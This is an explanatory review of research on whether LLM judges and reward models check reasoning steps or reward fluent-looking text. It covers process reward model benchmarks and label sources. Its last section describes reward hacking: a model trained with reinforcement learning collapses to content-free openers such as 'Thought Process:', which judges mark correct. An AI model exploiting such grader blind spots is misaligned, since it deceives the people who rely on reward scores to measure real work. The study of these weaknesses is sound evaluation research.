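# Do LLM judges and reward models verify reasoning steps or reward surface coherence?

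## What would it mean for a model to check a reasoning step?

Large language models usually work through a hard question in writing, step by step, before they answer. Researchers want to know whether those steps are good, but a model in training writes far more of them than human experts could read, so developers use other language models to do much of the grading. An evaluator is any model that scores another model's output. Its score can determine which of several answers a user sees or what a new model learns to do.

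An evaluator might give a solution a high score because it has worked out that each step follows from the question and the steps before it. Or it might be responding to features that good reasoning usually has but bad reasoning can have too, such as fluent sentences, consistent notation and the familiar layout of a worked solution.

### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest kind is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model with a grading prompt. It receives a question and a response, sometimes with a reference answer (a known correct answer), and returns a comment, a number, or a yes or no. *FAPO* (2025), which presents a training method that takes flawed solutions into account, includes two typical mathematics prompts that give the judge the problem, the true answer and a solution. With the first prompt, the judge returns "True" or "False" for the whole solution. The second numbers the solution's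 paragraphs, and the judge returns the index of the first one with an error, or −1 if there is none.

A generative reward model is a language model whose written verdict becomes a reward for training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the model receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns YES (a reward of 1) or NO (a reward of 0). Other designs return a fraction. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a critique before its verdict. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over 10 or 16 critiques. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a single critique would yield 0.75.

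An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one number between 0 and 1. Developers train it on solutions labeled 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The number then estimates the probability that a solution y to a question x is correct, which *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) writes as P(y is correct | x). An ORM has no reference answer to check against when it scores a solution. It can use everything in the solution, including the steps, to guess whether the final answer is right, but its training labels don't indicate which steps were sound.

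A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. At step k it receives the question and the first k steps, and estimates whether the solution is correct so far. To score a whole solution, Lee and colleagues take the lowest step score, so one bad step is enough to give the solution a low score, while Xu and colleagues take the score of the last step. The step labels may come from people, from another language model, or from automatic estimates of how often continuing from a step leads to the right answer. What the score means depends on which source is used.

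People put these evaluators to two main uses. One is measurement, which covers ranking models on a benchmark and also ranking several solutions to the same question. In best-of-N, a system samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score:

i* = argmax f(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

Here f is the evaluator. It only has to rank a good solution above the others, and it might do so without checking any step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. They argue that best-of-N results don't show in detail how well a PRM assesses steps, and that the results depend heavily on the model that wrote the solutions.

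The other use is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces solutions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the score on whether the answer matches a reference. A fixed rule can often check the match in mathematics, and a set of tests does the same job for code. Many other tasks have no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned reward models and LLM judges extend training to those tasks. Their scores, however, are only proxies for the real goal. A blind spot in the evaluator does more damage in training than in measurement, because training reinforces the errors that the evaluator misses.

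### Four properties that can come apart

Take a one-line solution to the problem "simplify 16/64":

16/64 = 1/4, cancelling the 6s.

Cancelling the 6s gives the right answer, but the step is invalid because 6 isn't a factor of either number. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 would give 1/4 instead of 1/2. Apart from trivial cases, cancelling a shared digit gives the correct value for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators.

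Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this fraction to illustrate what they call numerical coincidence. Numerical coincidence is one of six unsound routes to a right answer that they found in the output of a small Qwen3 model trained on answer-based rewards. It made up 22 of the 131 instances they counted.

The final answer's correctness is the easiest property to check. An answer checker compares 1/4 with the reference and returns "correct", regardless of the reasoning steps before it.

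Step validity is harder to check. A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps. A step verifier would need some grasp of when cancelling in a fraction is allowed, and it would return "wrong" for an invalid cancellation.

Surface coherence means that the text reads as connected, fluent and consistent reasoning, whether or not its steps are valid. A coherence detector would pass the line about 16/64 because it is grammatical, gives a reason and ends in a true equation.

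The last possibility is that the score tracks the solution's prospects, meaning how likely it is to end with the right answer from its current point. This solution has already reached the right answer, 1/4, so a score that tracked prospects would be high as well. A PRM's score can reflect prospects rather than correctness. According to Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of proofs and solutions by strong models, PRMs measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

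Models reach right answers through wrong steps often enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues had human experts examine solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% had at least one wrong step on grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest Olympiad-level set. Mang and colleagues found the same problem in leading models from 2025. They tested these models on 32 questions that their own small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were chosen to provoke unsound reasoning, these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

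The line between valid and invalid steps is also unclear, and benchmarks draw it differently, for example when steps are missing. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, and Pandit and colleagues give no credit for "X follows from Y" unless Y has proper support. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) treat whether each step follows from the ones before it as a separate question from whether essential intermediate steps are missing.

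Another question is how to judge the steps that follow a mistake. Suppose the solution above went on to say that 1/4 of 20 is 5. That inference is correct in itself but relies on an invalid step. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by looking only for the earliest error, while Pandit and colleagues mark every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. An evaluator could therefore do well under one convention and badly under the other.

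The vocabulary varies as well. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls a step coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. A solution that adds 42 without explaining where the number came from is not coherent in this sense, though it could still have surface coherence, which is a weaker requirement. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for a separate issue, whether the written steps match the computation that produced the answer.

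### How to tell a verifier from a coherence detector

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts a judge to assess the validity of the reasoning, not the writing style, and to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid, even when the answer is right. Whether a judge follows such instructions has to be tested. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which researchers edit a solution and see whether its score changes.

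The fraction shows how this works. The table gives the verdicts of three idealised evaluators on four short texts.

| Text | Answer checker | Coherence detector | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/64 = 1/4, dividing both by 16 | pass | pass | pass |
| 16/64 = 1/4, cancelling the 6s | pass | pass | fail |
| is 1/4 16/64, by 16 both we dividing | pass | fail | pass |
| 12/24 = 1/4, cancelling the 2s | fail | pass | fail |

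The second text breaks the first text's logic but keeps its surface form, while the third changes the surface form but keeps the logic. A verifier should score the second text lower than the first and the third the same as the first. A coherence detector's score should fall only when the text looks wrong.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for LLM judges, turns this into two requirements. The first is sensitivity, which means the judge should reverse its decision when an edit makes a good response bad but preserves its topic and structure. The second is invariance, which means the judge should keep its score when an edit changes only the layout or wording.

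*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite scientific sentences so that they claim more than their evidence supports. The rewrite must preserve every number, entity and finding, keep the same register and nearly the same length, and change only one aspect of the claim's scope. Without such limits, a judge could notice the edit by its style. Edits to mathematics pose another problem, because a changed number may contradict a later line, which a coherence detector can catch.

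Invariance to rewording is, on its own, weak evidence that a judge checks logic. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked two judges to find the faulty step in each of 285 records of step-by-step reasoning, where the error's location was known. When another model reworded the faulty step, GPT-4.1 went from 174 correct to 178 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 167 to 168, changes too small to distinguish from chance. The judges therefore showed no sign of depending on the exact wording. But a fluent paraphrase preserves both logic and fluency, so the score of a judge that only detected coherence would also hold steady. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires edits that change either the logic or the fluency while leaving the other intact.

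*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports different results on the two halves of the test for two PRMs, one from the Qwen family and one from Skywork. Changes of style barely affected their scores, but broken logic lowered the scores only in some cases. The Qwen model failed to penalise solutions that belonged to a different question but partly detected invented reasoning, and the Skywork model showed the reverse pattern.

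Results like that are a reason to treat "verifier" and "coherence detector" as the ends of a scale. Valid solutions tend to be coherent, so a model that learns to predict correctness can benefit from both kinds of cue. Some checks also belong to both kinds. Noticing that x was 3 in one line and 5 in the next is a test of consistency that also catches some invalid steps. An evaluator may be good at catching arithmetic slips and poor at catching unjustified claims, or it may check easy problems properly but judge hard ones by appearance. An experiment can establish which errors a particular evaluator catches, and on what material.

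Researchers disagree about which errors to use in these tests. Planted errors have known positions, which makes scoring simple. Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, and they use only natural errors.

### How researchers count success

An evaluator that passes every step in a set of 60 correct and 40 wrong ones has an accuracy of 60% without checking anything. The usual remedy is to measure two rates separately: A, the share of correct steps that the evaluator passes, and B, the share of wrong steps that it flags.

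Balanced accuracy = (A + B) / 2

Balanced F1 = 2AB / (A + B)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which stays close to the lower one. For the evaluator that passes everything, A is 100% and B is 0%, so balanced accuracy is 50% and balanced F1 is zero.

| Evaluator | Correct steps passed (of 60) | Wrong steps flagged (of 40) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
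| Passes everything | 60 | 0 | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient checker | 54 | 20 | 74% | 70% | 64% |

Zheng and colleagues call their measure "F1", but it is the balanced version. The ordinary F1 score combines A with precision, the share of passed steps that are correct, and would still give 75% to the evaluator that passes everything. Their task is also stricter than judging each step yes or no, since an evaluator gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the right step.

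A PRM returns numbers, so someone has to choose a cutoff between pass and fail. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish two ways the scores can fail. They may become inflated, which a higher cutoff can fix if every score rises by the same amount. They may also lose their connection with correctness, and no cutoff will help if right and wrong steps receive the same scores. The five PRM-style models in the study differed clearly in how they failed across 4,687 reasoning chains.

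The false acceptance rate, 1 − B, is the share of wrong steps or responses that the evaluator passes. The false alarm rate, 1 − A, is the share of correct ones that it flags. The lenient checker in the table has a false acceptance rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

Papers use "false positive rate" for both false acceptance and false alarm. Zhao and colleagues use it for false acceptance, specifically of "master keys", which are responses with no content that a judge marks as correct. Mittal and Arike use it for false alarm, the share of sound steps that a judge flags. Mang and colleagues use "false positive" in a third sense, for a solution that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning, like the one that cancels the 6s.

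## What are step scores trained to predict, and do they follow step correctness?

An evaluator learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. People and language models can examine a step itself before labeling it, but labels based on final answers or sampled continuations depend only on whether solutions reach the correct answer.

### Human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for individual reasoning steps that many later studies use. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of school competition problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

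The labelers sorted steps into three classes. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. "Positive" is therefore a stricter standard than validity, since a true remark that leads nowhere is only neutral. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on this data, they merged the positive and neutral classes, which brings the target close to validity:

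f(x, s₁, …, sₖ) ≈ P(step k is acceptable | x, s₁, …, sₖ)

Here x is the question and s₁ to sₖ are the steps so far.

Human labels can also be wrong. Lightman and colleagues accepted labelers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of the screening questions. They mostly chose solutions to label that their current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because these exposed the PRM's mistakes. Only about 14% of the labeled solutions reach the right answer, so PRM800K probably contains few solutions like the one that cancels the 6s in 16/64, where a bad step leads to the right answer.

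### Final-answer labels

When an outcome reward model (ORM) trains on a solution, every position has the same target, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The line that cancels the 6s gets a 1, even though the step is invalid, because the solution reaches the right answer. If a solution has nine valid steps and an error in the tenth that makes the answer wrong, all ten steps get a 0.

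Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model (PRM) in place of human labelers to compare three kinds of training label. They trained small reward models on identical solutions labeled with the large PRM's judgment of each step, its judgment of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. They then used each small model to select one solution out of 500. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, and whole-solution labels beat answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of whole-solution labels over answer checks to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct.

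Because the chosen solutions were graded by final answer, the experiment shows that step labels help a reward model find right answers. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model finds bad steps.

### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with an automatic estimate, and many PRMs have followed the same recipe. To label step k, a language model called the completer starts from the first k steps and writes N separate continuations, each ending in a final answer. The label depends on how many of those answers match the reference:

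soft label: mₖ = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label: 1 if mₖ > 0, otherwise 0

Suppose the completer continues eight times from "16/64 = 1/4, cancelling the 6s", and six of the continuations end at 1/4. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The soft label is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the solution succeeds, but it doesn't measure whether cancelling the digits is valid. Conversely, a valid first step on a very hard problem might lead to the right answer in only one of eight attempts, giving it a soft label of 0.125, far below the invalid step's.

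*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) states the method's assumption that a step's true label can be defined as the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reject that definition in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They distinguish a process reward model (PRM), which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. They argue that training on Monte Carlo labels produces value models that are mislabeled as PRMs.

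The training objective makes the same point. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains a PRM directly on soft labels with the loss

L = −[m log f + (1 − m) log(1 − f)]

where f is the PRM's score. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = m, so the ideal score for the digit-cancelling step is 0.75. More data and a larger model would bring the score closer to the step's prospects, and no closer to its validity.

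The estimates are also noisy. With a true success rate of 0.75 and eight continuations, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. A hard label is positive if at least one continuation succeeds. If the completer succeeds from a step one time in ten, the chance of a positive label with eight continuations is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The step could be a valid one on a hard problem or an invalid one from which the completer sometimes recovers, and the label is close to a coin toss in both cases.

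Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the lenient rule worked best. They tried cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8, and results worsened as the cutoff rose. After they filtered out doubtful examples, hard labels also clearly beat soft ones. They attribute this to the many correct steps with soft labels below 1, which blur the difference between right and wrong steps.

Changing the completer doesn't remove the problem. A stronger one will fail less often after a valid step, but it may also recover more often after an invalid one. *Athena* (2025) keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label the same way. This should remove some noise, but in the fraction example both completers would probably end at 1/4 and agree on the wrong label.

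How often Monte Carlo labels mislead depends on the task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies them to the reasoning behind software tests, comparing each step's success rate with that of the steps before it. When its researchers inspected 450 of these labels, they corrected 46, or about 10%. Seeing the existing labels may have made them more likely to agree, but the result suggests that labels based on success rates often match step correctness.

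### Labels from language models

A language model can also read each step and label it directly. These labels assess the step itself, but they inherit the model's weaknesses as a judge. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering, takes its labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The researchers labeled 50 examples themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also compared its labels with a frontier model's using κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches, and only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps were only a tenth of the sample, and they were judged on whether they added useful information, which is more subjective than validity.

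### Combining step scores

A PRM scores each step, but ranking solutions requires one score per solution. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.95, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, and the second step is probably wrong. The table compares this solution with one that scores 0.80 on every step.

| Rule | 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 |
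| Mean | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Using only the last step's score leaves out the suspicious step and ranks the first solution higher. The minimum and the product both give the second solution a much higher score, while the mean gives the two solutions nearly equal scores.

Lightman and colleagues used the product because it can be read as the probability that every step is correct, if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. But the product penalizes long solutions. A solution with 27 steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.25, slightly lower than that of the flawed four-step solution above.

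This reasoning doesn't apply to Monte Carlo scores. Each score is a forecast of the same event, a correct final answer, and multiplying four forecasts of one event doesn't give the probability of anything useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last forecast should be used as the score for the whole solution, because it is based on the most text. In their experiments, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language model.

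Scoring a solution by its last step makes a PRM work much like an ORM, since an early mistake counts only if it lowers the last step's score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still ranks solutions this way in its best-of-N tests, which use up to 128 solutions per question.

### How well the scores locate errors

ProcessBench tests PRMs on the steps themselves. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and the Olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. If the first three experts disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, and they discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of solutions, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases.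 Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%.

A PRM's answer is the first step it classifies as wrong. The table gives balanced F1 for selected evaluators, all from 2024 or January 2025. The scores come from two overlapping teams, Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
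| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini as a judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every evaluator in the table does worse on Olympiad-level problems than on grade-school ones, and the first two PRMs drop the most relative to their grade-school scores. The best result comes from o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that judges benefit from thinking about a step before judging it, whereas a PRM has to score it immediately. High scores on this benchmark don't guarantee good performance elsewhere, and evaluators do worse on harder proofs by stronger models.

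The PRMs in the table differ in size, base model and data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In a more controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench and best-of-8.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Balanced F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
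| Monte Carlo (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. The language model's labels improved error detection by about six points. The human labels led to even better detection with less than a third of the data, but they cover different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

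The averages obscure two different kinds of failure. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so it was passing nearly everything. The PRM trained on the larger Monte Carlo set wrongly flagged almost half of the correct solutions and found only 12% of the errors. The PRM trained on human labels passed 86% of the correct solutions and found 30% of the errors.

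Monte Carlo labels did better than human labels on easy problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the larger Monte Carlo set scored 74.0, and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. This is probably because a competent completer nearly always finishes an easy problem correctly after a valid step, so a drop in its success rate is a good sign of an error. On hard problems, its success rate is often low whether or not the step is valid.

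Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the strongest PRM in the first table, only on examples where Monte Carlo estimates and a language model agreed about where the error was. When they tested this filter on the 860,000 examples, it kept about 40% of them, and a PRM trained on those performed about as well as one trained on the full set with the language model's labels.

### PRMBench and errors of different kinds

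ProcessBench shows how often a PRM misses an error, but it doesn't sort errors by type. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce a particular kind of flaw into most of them. The result is 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular logic, redundant steps, and theorems applied where they don't hold. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes.

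The score, called PRMScore, is a weighted combination of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. People scored 83.8 and random guessing 50. The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8, although the researchers tested o1-mini on only 394 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, while Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, below chance.

Several PRMs were strongly biased towards passing steps. ReasonEval-7B passed 95.5% of correct steps and caught 21.2% of wrong ones. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B passed 95.0% and caught 13.0%. Its PRMScore of 54.2 is still higher than random guessing would get, but its balanced F1 would be about 23%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o was less lenient and caught 58.2% of wrong steps.

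Some of the low scores are weak evidence about how well a model judges validity. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 73.9 on the four categories that concern false or contradictory steps, but 50.4 on redundancy. A redundant step can be valid, in which case a strict step verifier should pass it. The model's score of 60.3 on the missing-condition category is more worrying, because a missing premise does break an argument.

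PRMBench draws its solutions from PRM800K, so they may also be in the training data of PRMs trained on PRM800K. This limits comparisons, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such PRMs out of its PRMBench results for this reason.

### Why best-of-N can hide missed steps

Zhang and colleagues compared four PRMs. Their scores at finding errors ranged from 28.9 to 56.5, but their best-of-8 accuracy stayed between 64.3% and 65.9%. All four did slightly worse than taking the most common answer among the eight solutions, which gave 66.2%.

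Best-of-N tests usually count a choice as correct if its final answer is right. For example, one solution to the 16/64 problem might divide both numbers by 16, a second might cancel the 6s, and a third might make a slip and end at 1/8. An evaluator that predicts whether the final answer is right will rate the first two highly and the third poorly. The test counts either of the first two as a correct choice, so it doesn't reveal that the evaluator gave a high rating to a solution with an invalid step.

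Checking steps carefully can even make a scorer worse at picking right answers. If the sample contains only the second and third solutions, the forecaster picks the second, which has the right answer. A step verifier would give both low scores and might choose either. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about real PRMs, and note that the problem is worse on harder questions, where flawed solutions with right answers are more common.

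A direct test used the solutions in ProcessBench that have a right answer but a wrong step. On the 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd's PRM located the error in 14.7%, Skywork-PRM-7B in 13.1%, and the PRM trained on human labels in 28.2%. The small version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM located it in 56.0% and the large version in 64.5%.

Two evaluators can be about equally good at choosing answers but differ widely in how well they find errors. The ORM Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B reached 68.9% on best-of-8, nearly level with the 69.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. But when Zhang and colleagues used the ORM to score solutions one step at a time, its balanced F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, about half that of the PRM.

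Several PRMs seem to rely on the answer as well. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the PRMs they tested, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N pushes them towards judging outcomes. The labels could contribute too, because a forecast of the final answer is bound to change most when the answer appears.

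Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between PRMScore and best-of-8 accuracy across seven PRMs (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRM scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench but beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at best-of-8, 74.3% to 73.4%. Seven models are a small sample, and their best-of-8 results all fell within 2.4 points of one another, so the ranking could easily have come out differently. The study shows that a good best-of-8 result is poor evidence of step checking, which matters more once a model trains against the PRM's scores. It doesn't show that step checking is useless for choosing answers.

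### What the scores respond to

If step scores don't reliably follow correctness, they may instead follow the quality of the prose. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, tested this by separating the prose from the mathematics. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct described in words what to do next, and another carried out the calculation. The researchers then trained reward models that received different parts of the text. The training data came from a tree search, which labeled each partial solution with an estimate of how often it leads to the right answer.

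Each reward model guided the solver by choosing the best of five candidates at every step. The table gives final-answer accuracy for reward models built on DeepSeek-Math-7B.

| What the reward model receives | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All prose and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All equations, no prose | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Latest equation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
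| Everything so far, plus the next step's prose without its equation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the prose made no significant difference on either dataset, or with a second base model, Qwen2-7B. The usefulness of these reward models therefore can't have come from fluent explanation. The earlier equations did help, since the model that received all of them beat the one that received only the latest. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models can assess logical coherence in mathematical language. It could equally mean that they have the narrower skill of checking whether numbers carry over correctly from line to line.

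The last model in the table barely helped, and Ma and colleagues also conclude from this that reward models struggle to judge logic expressed in ordinary language. But that model had the harder task of rating a plan before it was carried out, while the others received the resulting equation. On GSM8K, its Qwen2-7B version also did as well as the model that received only the latest equation. The experiment shows that plans are hard to score in advance, but it doesn't separate that difficulty from the difficulty of ordinary language.

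*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found signs that style does matter when a PRM scores unfamiliar text. The study used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven models, again by choosing the best of five candidates for each step. Some of the four standard mathematical models gained more than 70% in relative accuracy. The other three were reasoning models, which write long exploratory traces before answering: Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B. None of these gained accuracy, and it fell by as much as 14%.

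To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues trained linear models to predict the PRM's final score from the activity in each of its 28 layers. On solutions by standard models, the early layers barely predicted the score, and predictions improved only in the second half of the network. On traces by reasoning models, the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly handle simple properties of the text, so they infer that the PRM was matching surface patterns.

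They then broke the activity of a middle layer into 32,768 features and looked for those that were much more active on reasoning traces. Of the 50 they found, 10 responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical discussion, and the other 40 responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters.

The second result is tentative. The search selected features that distinguish one group of texts from another, and the groups differ obviously in formatting. The researchers did not switch the features off to see whether the scores changed, so the 40 features may not influence the scores at all. The study also covers only one PRM. The loss of accuracy under guidance is the firmer finding. It shows that a PRM can locate errors well in ordinary solutions and still be a bad guide to other kinds of text.

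Stronger causal evidence exists for a much simpler task. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (*The Validation Gap*, 2025) studied how four small language models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, check the addition of two single-digit numbers. In a typical example, the model reads a solution that states 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples, then must say whether the solution is valid.

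When only one of the two places had a wrong number (16 in one and 13 in the other), most of the models usually detected the error. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right about 99% of the time, but the general Qwen2.5-1.5B was right only about 60% of the time. When the same wrong number appeared in both places (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples), all four models had great difficulty, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%. Yet every model could give the correct sum when asked for it.

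Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to a few attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. These "consistency heads" were most active when the digits of the sum matched those of the conclusion. In effect, the models were comparing 16 with 16 without redoing the addition. To test this, the researchers recorded the activity of six of these heads on a text with mismatched numbers. Inserting that activity while the models processed a text with the same error in both places changed their verdicts.

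The models did compute the correct sum, but in later layers than the ones that checked the step. Copying information from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back to layer 1 raised the model's accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

In this case the check computes consistency rather than validity, and consistency is one part of surface coherence. The result covers small models from 2024, single-digit sums, and verdicts the models gave immediately. A judge that writes out its reasoning could redo the addition before it answers, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test that.

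## Why do some judges pass responses that contain no reasoning?

A judge that receives a reference answer has an easier task than the models that checked single-digit sums, because it only has to compare the response's final answer with the reference. A response with no answer should therefore always fail. But in 2025 Zhao and colleagues found that many judges, including some of the leading commercial models of the time, often pass such responses.

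### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the reference answer and decided the reward. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments).

The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. Training with a PRM's scores as the reward has produced a similar collapse onto an opening phrase.

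### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten fixed responses to see how common the fault was. Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three were English phrases that typically open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The last three were Chinese, Japanese and Spanish equivalents of "Solution".

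Each judge also received the question and its reference answer, and returned only YES or NO. General-purpose judges were prompted to compare just the final answers, and to return NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so every YES is a false acceptance.

The 18,252 questions came from five datasets. GSM8K, MATH, and a set of problems from four decades of the AIME, a difficult American school competition, are mathematical. Multi-subject RLVR has factual and commonsense questions from many fields, and NaturalReasoning has open-ended questions. The table gives false acceptance rates in percent, averaged over the ten responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any dataset.

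| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
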